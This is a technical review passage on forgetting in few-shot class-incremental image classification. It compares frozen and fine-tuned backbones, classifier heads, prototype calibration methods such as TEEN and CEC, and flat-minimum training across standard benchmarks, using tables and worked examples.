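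Two methods compared within the few-shot benchmark also rarely differ in only one respect. On the usual division of CIFAR-100, session accuracy fell by 27.0 points for the re-tuned iCaRL and 23.6 for the frozen network. On CUB-200, the drops were 34.7 and 22.1 points. iCaRL updates the backbone, stores images and uses distillation. Shi and colleagues do not give its accuracy separately for base and new classes, so its extra loss could come from forgetting base classes, learning new ones poorly, or both. To isolate the effect of scarce data, an experiment has to keep the method and the division of classes fixed and change only the number of images per new class. Tao and colleagues did this when they repeated their comparison with all the training images.

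## Experiments that vary the number of images per class

Researchers can test whether scarce images make forgetting worse by changing only the number of images per new class and measuring how much accuracy the base classes lose. Several FSCIL papers vary the number of images, but those described here report only the accuracy over base and new classes together. This combined accuracy rises with more images, but the results don't show whether the network forgets less.

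### Ten images and 500 images on miniImageNet

Tao and colleagues repeated their miniImageNet comparison with ten images per new class, then with all 500. The 500-image version is close to class-incremental learning with ample data, except that its base session is large. Their method, TOPIC, again outperformed the others in both versions, and they concluded that it also works for class-incremental learning in general. They plot session accuracy without separating base classes from new ones.

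The two versions differ in more than the number of images. A session with ten images per class still fits in one batch and gets 100 weight updates, but the same number of passes over 500 images per class would require about 2,000. Tao and colleagues give no separate schedule for the full-data runs. They also enlarged TOPIC for those runs, adding 20 nodes per session instead of five.

### Why a higher total need not mean less forgetting

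Final session accuracy on CIFAR-100 and miniImageNet weights base classes at 0.6 and new classes at 0.4. Suppose that going from five to 500 images per new class raises new-class accuracy from 20% to 60% but lowers base-class accuracy from 70% to 60%. Session accuracy rises from 50% to 60%, even though the network has forgotten more.

*Covariance-based Space Regularization for Few-shot Class Incremental Learning* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of adding classes on CIFAR-100, with five images per new class and the backbone frozen after the base session. The first uses prototypes alone. The second starts from the prototypes, then trains the classifier on the five images and on artificially altered versions of their features.

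| | Base classes, before | Base classes, after | New classes | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes alone | 76.87% | 71.15% | 20.65% | 50.95% |
| With classifier training | 76.87% | 69.32% | 23.38% | 50.94% |

The last column follows from the other figures. Training the classifier raised accuracy on new classes by 2.7 points and lowered it on base classes by 1.8 points. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so these effects would be hard to see in a graph of session accuracy.

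### Runs with one to 50 images

Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2020), in *MgSvF*, tried 5, 10, 20 and 50 images per new class on all three benchmarks. Their method trains two copies of the backbone, one at ten times the learning rate of the other. The slow copy preserves old features, and the fast copy adapts to new classes. The classifier joins the features from both copies and picks the class with the nearest prototype. Old prototypes stay fixed, so accuracy on an old class can fall when later training moves its images' features away from its prototype.

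Session accuracy rose with the number of images per class, and the gap between the runs widened in later sessions. The gap would widen even if only the new classes improved, because they make up more of the test in later sessions. For example, if extra images added 20 points to new-class accuracy, session accuracy on CIFAR-100 would be 1.5 points higher after the first few-shot session and 8 points higher after the last. But the gap would also widen if forgetting built up faster with fewer images.

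After the last session, average forgetting was more than five points lower for Zhao and colleagues' method than for a version with a single backbone, but they do not report it separately for each number of images per class. Their CUB-200 run with 50 images per class is also hard to interpret, because that dataset has only about 30 training images per class.

Hu and colleagues varied the number of images per class from 1 to 10 on CUB-200 and found that accuracy rose with more images and stayed stable across sessions even with one image. *Generalized Incremental Learning under Concept Drift across Evolving Data Streams* (2025) varied the number from 1 to 20 on a version of CIFAR-100 with corrupted images, and attributed the benefit of more images to better information about the new classes. Both experiments measured overall accuracy.

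*Open Horizons* (Bhatti, Karakay and colleagues, 2025) gives exact figures from a small university course project. The project tested simplified versions of three FSCIL methods on CIFAR-10, which has ten broad classes such as cats and trucks. The base session has seven classes, and each of three later sessions adds one. All convolutional layers stay frozen after the base session. The last three rows give final accuracy over all ten classes, by the number of images per new class.

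| | Self-promoted | OrCo | ConCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base classes, before | 74.01% | 95.91% | 94.23% |
| One image | 47.3% | 70.2% | 72.2% |
| Five images | 53.5% | 78.4% | 83.2% |
| Ten images | 52.1% | 78.7% | 84.7% |

ConCM, which corrects new prototypes using patterns found in the base classes, gained 11.0 points between one image and five, but only 1.5 between five and ten. The expected squared error in a prototype shrinks similarly. It falls by 80% from one image to five, and by another 10% of the original amount from five to ten. ConCM's smaller second gain is therefore consistent with an improvement in the new classes. Self-promoted declined slightly between five images and ten, but the difference is 14 of the 1,000 test images and could be chance.

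These totals put limits on how much ConCM forgot. Base classes make up 70% of the test images. With one image per new class, base accuracy must have ended at 60.3% or more, because even perfect accuracy on the new classes would contribute only 30 points to the total of 72.2%. With ten images, the minimum is 78.1%. If base accuracy did not rise, it fell by between 0 and 34 points with one image and by between 0 and 16 points with ten. These ranges overlap, so the totals don't show whether ConCM forgot more with one image than with ten.

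A frozen backbone also limits what the experiments by Hu and colleagues and by Bhatti and colleagues can show, because the features never change and the number of new images can affect only the classifier.

Two experiments outside the few-shot benchmarks measured losses on earlier material. Taheri and colleagues held the number of updates fixed and found less forgetting with more images, while Cao and colleagues let the updates grow with the data and found more forgetting. In *Gradient-Free Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision Models via Agentic Coding*, Islam (2026) studied a different task, finding and outlining objects in images. Fine-tuning lowered a standard accuracy score on the original classes by 49.1 points with five images per new class and by 51.3 points with either 10 or 20.

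### Does updating the backbone pay when images are plentiful?

In few-shot comparisons, a frozen backbone usually beats one that keeps training. If scarce images are the reason, training the backbone should help when every new class has hundreds of images. *CIFNet* (Dopico-Castro, Fontenla-Romero et al., 2025) compares both approaches on CIFAR-100 with 500 images per class. There is no large base session, so the network learns five or ten classes at a time from the start. All methods use ResNet18. The table lists some of the final accuracies.

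| Method | Backbone | Five classes per session | Ten classes per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, no protection | updated | 5.25% | 9.02% |
| iCaRL | updated, no pre-training | 34.87% | 40.76% |
| DER | updated, no pre-training | 57.34% | 59.03% |
| TagFex | updated, pre-trained | 67.83% | 69.30% |
| CIFNet | frozen, pre-trained | 59.26% | 59.57% |
| ACIL | frozen, pre-trained | 66.76% | 67.11% |
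| DS-AL | frozen, pre-trained | 67.05% | 67.43% |

Training on many images per class did not prevent forgetting. With five classes per session, plain fine-tuning ended at 5.25% accuracy, barely above the 5% that a network would score by recognising only the latest five classes.

The frozen methods avoid gradient descent when they add classes. They calculate the classifier's weights directly, using a form of least-squares regression. In its basic form, the solution is

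$$W=\Big(\sum_i\varphi(x_i)\varphi(x_i)^\top+\lambda I\Big)^{-1}\sum_i\varphi(x_i)\,y_i^\top$$

where $y_i$ has a one for the correct class of image $i$ and zeros elsewhere, $\lambda$ keeps the weights small, and $I$ is the identity matrix. Each new session adds its own terms to the two sums. With a frozen backbone, the final weights are therefore the same as if all the images had arrived at once. ACIL applies this idea after a fixed random transformation of the features. CIFNet instead leaves the weights of old classes unchanged and uses stored features to teach the new outputs not to respond to old classes.

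TagFex, which updates its backbone, had the highest accuracy on CIFAR-100. It led the best method with a frozen backbone by only 0.8 points with five classes per session and 1.9 points with ten. TagFex also enlarges its network as classes arrive, so this lead may not come only from updating the backbone. In the ten-class runs, it used about 19 times as much energy as CIFNet.

On the other two datasets, the frozen methods did far better. With ten classes per session, DS-AL finished at 88.82% on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, compared with 73.32% for TagFex. On CORe50, a collection of 50 objects filmed on video, DS-AL finished at 83.62% and TagFex at 52.53%. Pre-training probably explains part of the result on ImageNet-100, because it may have included the same images, though without labels.

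Freezing can therefore work well with hundreds of images per class, provided that the backbone already has good features. In the usual few-shot benchmarks, the backbone learns these features in the base session. Without pre-training, a network frozen after its first five or ten classes would have much narrower features. *Scalable Class-Incremental Learning Based on Parametric Neural Collapse* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for ample data that freezes trained parts of the backbone and adds a small new block in each session. The base session includes about half the classes so that the frozen features will be useful for later ones.

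The success of frozen networks in FSCIL is therefore weak evidence that scarce images cause more forgetting. TagFex's small lead on CIFAR-100 may mean that updating the network helps more when there are more images, but this could be because the network learns new classes better, with no change in forgetting.

### What else changes with the number of images

The number of updates is the most obvious confound, but it may have stayed nearly constant in the runs of Zhao and colleagues. They train for 50 passes per session with batches of 128, so a CIFAR-100 session of 25, 50 or 100 images would fit in one batch. Only the version with 50 images per class, or 250 per session, would need two. The number of updates usually differs much more in comparisons between few-shot and full-data runs.

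The learning rate also affects how visible any extra forgetting is. In few-shot sessions on CIFAR-100, *PKI* uses an initial rate of 0.25, while Zhao and colleagues use 0.00001 for their fast backbone. These rates are not directly comparable, because Zhao and colleagues use Adam, which rescales gradients so that each weight moves by roughly the learning rate or less at every step. Even so, 50 steps at their rate would move a weight by only about 0.0005. Any extra forgetting caused by scarce images might be invisible in that experiment but large at a higher rate. Using the same rate for every run would not solve this, since a rate that suits five images may be a poor choice for 500.

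Differences in base session size make comparisons between benchmarks unreliable. A small base session gives the network fewer classes to forget and an easier first test, but it may also produce features that transfer badly. *Few-Shot Class-Incremental Model Attribution Using Learnable Representation From CLIP-ViT Features* (2025) compares base sessions of 8, 12 and 16 classes in a task of identifying which AI model generated an image. Fewer base classes gave higher accuracy in the early sessions. More recent image generators also made better base classes than older ones.

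Storing more images of old classes can raise accuracy substantially. When Tao and colleagues used stored images to hold features in place on CIFAR-100, final accuracy rose from 19.21% with 50 images to 28.89% with 1,600. A memory of fixed size gives less protection when a session has more new images, because old images then make up a smaller share of each batch. Suppose a network replays five images from each of 60 base classes. In a session with 25 new images, a random batch of 128 contains about 118 old images and ten new ones. With 2,500 new images, it contains about 14 old images and 114 new ones.

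Batch normalisation may also differ between the few-shot and ample-data experiments. Batch normalisation layers rescale features using averages and variances, which training normally updates from the current batch. Tao and colleagues kept the values from the base session because a few new images could not provide good estimates. An ample-data experiment that updates these values changes the backbone in a way that the few-shot experiment does not.

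In long sequences, average forgetting could also rise with the number of images per class simply because the network learns the classes added early better, so its accuracy on them can fall further. Measuring forgetting only on the base classes avoids this, because they start at the same accuracy in every run.

### An experiment that would settle the question

A controlled test would train one network on the 60 base classes of CIFAR-100 and then copy it. Each copy would learn the same five new classes, but from a different number of images per class (5, 10, 20, 50 or 500). All copies would use the same batch normalisation values and no stored images.

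The experiment would need three training schedules. In the first, every copy would make 100 updates with 25 images per batch. The five-image copy would see the same 25 images every time, while the 500-image copy would see each of its 2,500 images once. Because only the variety of images would differ, this schedule would test the noise argument directly. In the second, every copy would make the same number of passes through its data, as often happens in practice. In the third, each copy would train until it reached the same low loss on its own training images. The researchers should repeat all three at several learning rates.

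Experimenters should record base-class and new-class accuracy throughout training, not just at the end, so that they can compare copies of the model that recognise the new classes equally well. Suppose the copy trained on five images per class has lost ten points of base-class accuracy by the time it reaches 40% on the new classes, while the copy trained on 500 has lost only three. Learning from few images would then cause more forgetting for the same new-class accuracy, even if the 500-image copy forgot more by the end of its training.

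Averages can also hide large differences between classes. Tamajo, Dasmahapatra and Attar (2026), in *Understanding Imbalanced Forgetting in Rehearsal-Based Class-Incremental Learning*, studied ample-data CIL with an equal share of stored images for each old class. In 12% of the sessions, the network forgot one class heavily while accuracy on another rose slightly above its original level. They measure forgetting as the relative drop in a class's accuracy since the session that introduced it, so a fall from 80% to 60% gives 0.25 and a fall from 20% to zero gives 1. This measure would suit the base classes in the proposed test, since each has the same starting accuracy in every copy.

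The researchers would measure base accuracy on 6,000 test images, which gives a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points at 70% accuracy, and new-class accuracy on only 500, which gives a standard error of about two points. The choice of training images and classes adds further variation, so they would need to repeat the experiment with several base networks, class divisions and random draws of images.

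These experiments should also measure base accuracy a second time with only the 60 base classes as options, to separate damage to the old classes from competition with the new ones. Testing a frozen network with prototypes computed from the same images would show how much of that competition arises without further training.

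## Which part of the network loses the old classes, and which classes are confused

Base accuracy can collapse for two reasons. Training on new classes may change the backbone, so that old images no longer produce the features the head relies on. Or the features may stay useful while the head starts to score new classes above old ones. Freezing the backbone after the base session separates the two causes, because any later loss of base accuracy must come from the head.

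As the mathematical arguments predict, trained networks mostly err by labeling old classes as new, while frozen networks mostly err by labeling new classes as old.

### Freezing the backbone does not protect the head

Zhang, Song and colleagues compared several versions of a network on CUB-200. The standard linear head multiplies weights by features, while the cosine head compares only the angle between them. A third head uses the distance to a class average, and a fourth (DeepEMD) matches regions of the image. In the few-shot sessions, they trained the classifier for 100 epochs at a learning rate of 0.1. In some versions, each class's weights started as the average of its features.

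| Head | Backbone | Class averages | After the base session | After the first few-shot session | After the last session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | trained | no | 71.02% | 2.70% | 0.53% |
| Linear | frozen | no | 71.02% | 7.22% | 3.92% |
| Cosine | trained | no | 73.32% | 35.53% | 0.52% |
| Cosine | frozen | no | 74.36% | 48.50% | 30.36% |
| Linear | frozen | yes | 66.58% | 59.38% | 32.76% |
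| Distance | frozen | yes | 67.75% | 59.11% | 41.62% |
| DeepEMD | frozen | yes | 75.35% | 70.69% | 47.60% |
| Cosine | frozen | yes | 75.52% | 70.95% | 49.31% |

When the whole network was trained, the linear and cosine heads both ended at about 0.5%, the score a network would get by giving the same answer to every image. Freezing the backbone raised the cosine head to 30.36% but the linear head to only 3.92%.

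The first few-shot session, which tests 100 base classes and ten new ones, shows most clearly that the damage occurred outside the backbone. The frozen linear network's accuracy in that session was 7.22%. Even if it got every new-class image wrong, its base accuracy would be only about 7.9%. It therefore lost at least 63 points of base accuracy in one session, although the backbone's weights did not change.

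The cosine head lost less. With a frozen backbone, its base accuracy fell by 21 to 31 points in that session, depending on how many new-class images it classified correctly. With a trained backbone, it fell by 34 to 44 points. The head alone therefore accounted for a loss of at least 21 points.

The network may have kept its information about the old classes despite these figures. Zhang, Song and colleagues write that only the classifier for new classes adapts in the few-shot sessions, although they don't repeat this for each row of the comparison. If this is true of the frozen linear network, its old-class scores on old images would be unchanged. Accuracy would still be 71.02% if the network could choose only among the 100 base classes, and the whole loss would come from new classes outscoring old ones. If the old classes' weights also changed, training on new images would have lowered the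 old classes' scores as well.

The network can misclassify images of old classes as new classes even when the old weights stay fixed, because each training step on a new image also raises the new class's score on old images with similar features.

In a linear head, the new weights can also grow longer. Suppose the features of an image from an old class lie 20 degrees from the weights of its own class and 60 degrees from those of a new class. If the features and both weight vectors have length one, the scores are 0.94 and 0.50, and the model predicts the old class. If the new weight vector doubles in length, its score rises to 1.00 and the model predicts the new class. Weight length doesn't affect the scores in a cosine head, which probably explains much of its advantage here.

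Using class averages as classifier weights raised the frozen linear head's accuracy from 3.92% to 32.76% and the frozen cosine head's from 30.36% to 49.31%. In the first few-shot session, the cosine head with averages lost at most 7.5 points of base accuracy. An average already points towards its class's images, so the network does not have to learn that direction by gradient descent from a handful of examples. The averages seem to have replaced the base classes' weights too, since the linear head's accuracy after the base session was 4.4 points lower with averages than without.

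Freezing the backbone raised final accuracy by 29.8 points with the cosine head but only 3.4 points with the linear head. The comparison did not test class averages with an unfrozen backbone, so the results do not show how much freezing helps when class averages are used. A lower learning rate would probably have reduced the damage to both the backbone and the head.

The head's weakness is not specific to few-shot learning. Van de Ven and colleagues saw a similar collapse on CIFAR-100 with frozen convolutional layers and 500 images per class. The CUB-200 results show that a head can also fail badly after training on five images per class, but they do not show how the amount of forgetting varies with sample size.

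### A head that adapts to all the classes

Fixed class averages can become less useful as classes are added, because a feature that separates a class from its neighbours in one session may not separate it from later arrivals. Zhang, Song and colleagues give the example of wheels, which distinguish a car from a dog or a cup but not from another vehicle. Their continually evolved classifier (CEC) therefore adjusts the weights of every class, old and new, after each session.

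CEC does this with a graph attention network, which lets each class draw information from the others. For classes $j$ and $k$ with weights $w_j$ and $w_k$, it computes

$$r_{jk}=(Aw_j)^\top(Bw_k),\qquad a_{jk}=\frac{e^{r_{jk}}}{\sum_h e^{r_{jh}}},\qquad w_j'=w_j+\sum_k a_{jk}\,Uw_k$$

The relation $r_{jk}$ determines how much class $k$ influences class $j$, and the shares $a_{jk}$ add up to one. CEC learns the matrices $A$, $B$ and $U$ from base images and freezes them before the first few-shot session. The same matrices work for any number of classes. CEC uses the five images of a new class to compute its weight vector, but not to train the matrices that adjust that vector.

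CEC learns the rule by simulating incremental learning on the base classes. In each round, it treats some base classes as old and others as new, and rotates all images of each simulated new class by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. It builds a head from a small sample, adjusts the weights with the graph, and tests the result on other images from the same classes. It then uses the errors on those images to train the graph.

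The rotation is necessary because the backbone already separates the base classes well. Training failed when Zhang, Song and colleagues split the base classes into two groups without rotating them. They suggest this was because the network could classify the images without using the graph. Large rotations make the pretend new classes unfamiliar, while small ones leave them too easily confused with the originals. Rehearsal worked best with 15 classes and one image per class.

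On CUB-200, CEC ended at 52.28% accuracy, compared with 49.31% for class averages and a cosine head. Adding the graph without CEC's rehearsal gave 49.15%, so the graph alone did not help. The rehearsal also fine-tunes the last layer of the backbone at a low learning rate, so some of the three-point gain may come from better features.

The gains were smaller on the other benchmarks, 1.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.0 on miniImageNet. They are modest compared with the rise from 0.52% to 49.31% that came from freezing the backbone and using class averages. But CEC shows that changing the weights of old classes need not be harmful. It learned how to make these changes from many base images, rather than making them through the gradient steps that fit 25 or 50 new images.

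### Fine-tuned networks label old classes as new

A confusion matrix counts how often a classifier gives each label to images of each true class. Tao and colleagues plotted these matrices for ResNet18 on miniImageNet after the last session. The network trained with plain fine-tuning tended to label images from all 95 earlier classes as one of the five newest classes.

EEIL and Rebalance made this mistake less often but still predicted the new classes too often, even though both use stored images and distillation. Most of TOPIC's predictions lay on the diagonal of the confusion matrix, where the predicted class matches the true class.

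The confusion matrices fit the account of the head given above, but they cannot show on their own whether the errors come from the head or the backbone. These methods update both, and a changed backbone could also make the network mistake old images for new classes. The matrices do distinguish catastrophic forgetting from a general loss of accuracy, because the fine-tuned network assigns old images to a small group of recent classes, while random errors would spread them over many labels.

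### Frozen networks label new classes as old

*Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning via Training-Free Prototype Calibration* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) measures, for methods that freeze the backbone, the share of base-class images labelled as any new class and the share of new-class images labelled as any base class. The table compares FACT, which prepares the feature space for future classes during base training, with TEEN, the paper's own method, which corrects the prototypes.

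| | CIFAR-100, first few-shot session | CIFAR-100, last session | miniImageNet, first few-shot session | miniImageNet, last session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACT: base images labelled as new | 2.05% | 11.75% | 2.07% | 5.58% |
| FACT: new images labelled as base | 66.60% | 49.27% | 72.40% | 66.55% |
| TEEN: base images labelled as new | 4.03% | 18.75% | 8.02% | 19.97% |
| TEEN: new images labelled as base | 57.40% | 36.65% | 46.40% | 26.35% |

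A network trained with FACT misclassifies most new-class images as base classes at first, and about half or more at the end. It misclassifies very few base-class images as new classes. Tao and colleagues' fine-tuned networks show the opposite pattern.

Part of the imbalance comes from the number of classes on each side. After the first few-shot session, every image has 64 possible wrong labels. For an image from a new class, 60 of these are base classes, while for an image from a base class, only five are new classes. Even a network that spread its errors evenly across the wrong labels would therefore label a much larger share of new-class images as base classes than of base-class images as new ones.

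By the last session, 60 of the 99 possible wrong labels for a new-class image are base classes. A network that got every such image wrong and spread its errors evenly would label 61% of them as base classes. FACT does so for 66.55% of new-class images on miniImageNet, so it must favor base classes there. Its rate of 49.27% on CIFAR-100 does not require such a preference, because a network that misclassified 81% of new-class images and spread its errors evenly would produce the same rate.

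The errors also concentrate on particular base classes. For each new class, Wang, Zhou and colleagues ranked the base classes by the angle between their prototypes and the new class's prototype. With plain prototypes on CIFAR-100, 73.01% of the misclassified images from new classes were labeled as one of the ten most similar base classes after the first few-shot session, although those ten made up 16% of the possible wrong labels. After the last session, the ten most similar base classes received 50.91% of these errors and made up 10% of the possible wrong labels.

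This result follows partly from the method, because the same prototypes define similarity and determine the predictions. An image is more likely to lie near a prototype that is close to its own class's prototype. But Wang, Zhou and colleagues also found that the similarities make sense to a person, even though the backbone never trained on the new classes. The frozen features therefore contain useful information about which classes a new class resembles, and TEEN uses this information.

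### How TEEN moves the new prototypes

TEEN moves each new prototype towards the base prototypes that resemble it. For a new prototype $c_n$ and a base prototype $c_b$, it computes a weight from their cosine similarity:

$$v_{b,n}=\frac{e^{\tau\cos(c_b,c_n)}}{\sum_i e^{\tau\cos(c_i,c_n)}}$$

The sum runs over all base classes, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the most similar ones dominate. TEEN then replaces the new prototype with

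$$\bar c_n=\alpha c_n+(1-\alpha)\sum_b v_{b,n}c_b$$

A smaller $\alpha$ gives the base classes more influence. Wang, Zhou and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5 on miniImageNet and CUB-200, and they report 0.1 for CIFAR-100, which by this formula leaves only a tenth of the original prototype. They used $\tau=16$ on all three benchmarks, so a base class with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the new class receives about 25 times the weight of one with 0.6. None of these steps requires further training.

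Moving new prototypes closer to base prototypes can correct a bias towards base classes because a prototype from five images contains a large sampling error. Mixing it with base prototypes, which come from hundreds of images, reduces that error but also moves the prototype away from the true centre of its class.

The earlier example of noisy prototypes shows the trade-off, using distances for simplicity although TEEN uses angles. In that example, the average squared distance from an image to its true class mean was 1, and the squared distance between the means of the new class and the base class was 0.3. The results below use $\alpha=0.5$ and take this base class as the only neighbour. The margin is the average squared distance to the wrong prototype minus the average squared distance to the right one.

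| | Original prototype | Prototype after mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error from sampling | 0.200 | 0.051 |
| Squared error from the deliberate shift | 0 | 0.075 |
| Margin for new-class images | 0.102 | 0.177 |
| Margin for base-class images | 0.498 | 0.124 |

The mixed prototype is closer to the new class's images on average, because mixing reduces sampling error by more than the error the shift adds. It is also much closer to the base class's images. New-class images therefore become easier to classify correctly, and base-class images become harder. In this example, the prototype is closest to the new class's images at $\alpha=0.6$. At $\alpha=0.1$, too much mixing reduces the margin for new-class images to about 0.055, which is lower than with no mixing.

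The miniImageNet error counts below, taken after the second few-shot session, show the same trade-off. The row for other new classes can be calculated from the other two rows on new-class images.

| | FACT | TEEN |
|---|---|---|
| New images given the correct label | 17.10% | 34.60% |
| New images labelled as another new class | 12.30% | 26.80% |
| New images labelled as base | 70.60% | 38.60% |
| Base images labelled as new | 3.42% | 11.35% |

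TEEN reduced the share of new-class images misclassified as base classes by 32 percentage points. Accuracy on the new classes rose by only a little over half that amount, because confusion among the new classes also increased.

In the last session on miniImageNet, TEEN mislabelled 1,054 new-class images as base classes, compared with 2,662 for FACT. But it mislabelled 1,198 base-class images as new classes, compared with FACT's 335. After the first few-shot session on CIFAR-100, TEEN made more errors than FACT when counting both directions, 529 to 456, because there are so many base-class images at that stage.

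The share of base images labelled as new more than tripled. Some of those images may already have had a wrong base label, so base accuracy may have fallen by less than that share rose. Wang, Zhou and colleagues call the harm to base classes negligible, which fairly describes session accuracy on miniImageNet (52.08% for TEEN and 50.49% for FACT in the final session) but not the increase in these errors.

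Measured by performance drop, TEEN also forgets slightly less than FACT (21.45 points versus 22.07), but it misclassifies many more base-class images as new classes. Neither result comes from lost features, because both methods keep the backbone frozen during the few-shot sessions.

### The same error in other networks

*SAFA-SNN* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) also finds that images from new classes are misclassified as base classes much more often than the reverse. It studies spiking neural networks, whose units communicate through brief pulses and which can run on little power. To correct the imbalance, the method projects each new prototype onto the space spanned by the base prototypes, then mixes the result with the original prototype. Like TEEN, it uses well-estimated base classes to adjust poorly estimated new ones.

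On CIFAR-100, SAFA-SNN ended with 16.68% accuracy on new classes, compared with 14.95% for a spiking version of TEEN. Final base accuracy, calculated from the published harmonic means, was about 73% for SAFA-SNN and 62% for TEEN, so most of SAFA-SNN's advantage in session accuracy comes from the base classes. SAFA-SNN also changes how the network trains in the base session, so its better result is weak evidence that its prototype correction helps.

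Between the first and last few-shot sessions, SAFA-SNN's accuracy on new classes fell from 28.80% to 16.68%, while its accuracy on base classes fell only from about 77% to 73%. Forgetting may not explain the whole drop in new-class accuracy, because the average covers a different set of classes in each session. The later classes may be harder, and the model has to choose among more classes each time.

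Researchers have since looked for better corrections. *Enhancing Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning via Training-Free Bi-Level Modality Calibration* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses a pre-trained network that relates images to text, again without further training. *Unlocking Prototype Potential* (2026) starts with prototypes from a frozen pre-trained backbone and builds up a pool of offsets to correct them as new classes arrive.

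*Tripartite Weight-Space Ensemble for Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning* (2025) argues that a frozen backbone limits how well a network can adapt to new classes. It instead updates the whole network, then blends the weights of the base model, the previous session's model and the current model, especially in their heads. The emphasis on heads fits the CUB-200 results, in which protecting the backbone alone did little for a linear head.

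### Why frozen networks prefer base classes

Sampling error, which makes a new prototype a poor match for its own class, is one proposed cause of confusion between classes. Alternatively, the backbone may have learned features that suit only the base classes, it may respond to the wrong parts of an image, or the rule for choosing the nearest prototype may put the boundary in the wrong place. These causes would need different remedies.

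Frozen features contain a good deal of information about unfamiliar classes. Wang, Zhou and colleagues cite an accuracy of 73.68% for prototypes from five images per class in ordinary few-shot tests on miniImageNet, where the network chooses among five new classes. Random guessing would give 20%. New-class accuracy is much lower in the incremental test, partly because the base classes are also options. The two tests use different training set-ups, so the gap does not exactly measure the effect of those extra options.

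Tang and colleagues studied vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate the patches to one another. They found that features from intermediate layers are less specific to the base classes than features from the final layer, and more useful for new classes. A module that uses the intermediate features to correct the final ones almost doubled their accuracy on new classes.

This is good evidence that the final layer discards or hides information that would help with new classes, but weaker evidence about why images of new classes get classified as base classes. The module also lowered accuracy on base classes, so some of the gain could come from shifting the balance between base and new classes, as with TEEN, rather than from better features.

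Zhou, Lyu and colleagues link confusion between old and new classes to the image regions that the network relies on. During base training, the network can learn to rely on any region that separates the base classes, even if that region doesn't describe the whole object. For example, if beak shape is enough to distinguish the base species in a collection of birds, the network may rely on the beak and confuse a new species with an old one that has a similar beak, even if their wings are quite different.

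A map of the regions that influence a prediction can support this explanation, but a region the network attends to may not be the cause of the error. A stronger test is to cover that region and check whether the network still gives the new image the base label. Because covering any part of an image can change the prediction, the test needs a control in which an unrelated region of the same size is covered.

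The explanation behind ADBS, a 2025 method, is that the nearest-prototype rule places the decision boundary halfway between two prototypes, regardless of how widely each class spreads. Base training pulls images of the same base class together but doesn't do this for new classes, so their features may be more scattered.

A simple example shows the effect without sampling error. Suppose two prototypes are one unit apart, and the features of each class are normally distributed around its prototype along the line between them, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for the base class and 0.5 for the new class. A boundary at the midpoint misclassifies 0.6% of base images and 15.9% of new ones. Moving it to 0.35 units from the base prototype changes these rates to 4.0% and 9.7%. The average error falls from 8.2% to 6.8%, but the base class again loses accuracy.

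An experimenter could separate these causes by keeping one backbone frozen and computing each new class's prototype from 500 images instead of five. Any errors that disappear would be due to sampling. Adjusting the boundaries for the spread of each class, while keeping the same features and 500-image prototypes, would then show how much the midpoint rule contributes. Errors that remain after both changes would probably come from the features.

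Adjusting the boundaries is harder with few images. If features are normally distributed, the standard error of a class's estimated variance in one direction is about 71% of the true variance with five images, compared with 6% with 500. A class that happens to have five similar training images will appear much more compact than it is, and a boundary based on that estimate could exclude many of its other images.

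## Experiments that change how the base classes are trained

If the backbone is frozen after base training, base training alone determines which features the network has for new classes. If later sessions update the backbone, base training still affects how easily those updates reduce accuracy on the old classes. Several methods therefore change base training, and each tests an idea about what goes wrong in later sessions.

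A network may reach a higher final accuracy without forgetting less, because it recognizes new classes better or was more accurate to begin with. On CIFAR-100, a network that starts five points higher and keeps that lead on the base classes ends three points higher overall, even if it is no more accurate on new classes.

### Flat minima

Near a minimum of the base loss, the damage from a weight change depends on the size of the change and the curvature of the loss. F2M, the flat-minimum method of Shi and colleagues, is designed to reduce both.

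They call a minimum $b$-flat if the base loss stays the same when every weight moves by up to $b$ in either direction, and rises beyond that range. Real networks may have no such minimum, so F2M looks for an approximate one. At each step of base training, it adds random noise $\epsilon_j$ to the backbone weights $\theta$, repeats this $M$ times, and minimises the average

$$\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left[L_{\text{base}}(\theta+\epsilon_j,\psi)+\frac{\lambda}{C_0}\sum_{c}\lVert p_c(\theta+\epsilon_j)-p_c(\theta)\rVert^2\right]$$

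Here $\psi$ stands for the head's weights, $C_0$ for the number of base classes and $p_c$ for the prototype of class $c$. The second term penalizes changes in the prototypes when the weights change. F2M needs this term because it saves the base prototypes once and reuses them in every later session.

Training with noise in the weights penalises curvature in the loss. If the noise is drawn uniformly between $-b$ and $b$, the average of the first term is roughly $L_{\text{base}}+\frac{b^2}{6}\operatorname{tr}H$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $L_{\text{base}}$ with respect to the weights that receive noise. Shi and colleagues tested this by adding noise to trained networks 1,000 times. The mean squared change in loss on test images was 0.080 for F2M and 0.458 for ordinary training.

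In each few-shot session, F2M fine-tunes the backbone on the new images and a few stored images from earlier few-shot sessions. It then clamps the weights, so any weight outside the allowed range moves back to the edge of that range. With $b=0.01$, a weight that started at 0.250 and moved to 0.273 returns to 0.260. F2M also scales all prototypes to the same length.

The table shows session accuracy on a random division of CIFAR-100 after Shi and colleagues removed parts of the method. The last row shows results for their frozen network with prototypes.

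| Version | After the base session | After the first few-shot session | After the fourth | After the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, no protection | 65.18% | 60.83% | 23.75% | 6.45% |
| Clamping only | 65.18% | 59.48% | 50.09% | 42.55% |
| F2M without clamping | 64.71% | 59.54% | 41.68% | 36.01% |
| F2M without the prototype term | 64.55% | 61.27% | 51.60% | 44.08% |
| F2M without equal prototype lengths | 64.71% | 61.75% | 52.27% | 44.43% |
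| Full F2M | 64.71% | 61.99% | 52.55% | 44.67% |
| Frozen backbone | 65.18% | 61.67% | 51.86% | 43.83% |

Clamping alone recovered 36.1 points, and adding the rest of F2M recovered only 2.1 more. Without clamping, the rest of F2M still recovered 29.6 points. The two benefits overlap because forgetting depends on both how far the weights move and how sharply the loss curves, so reducing one makes the other matter less.

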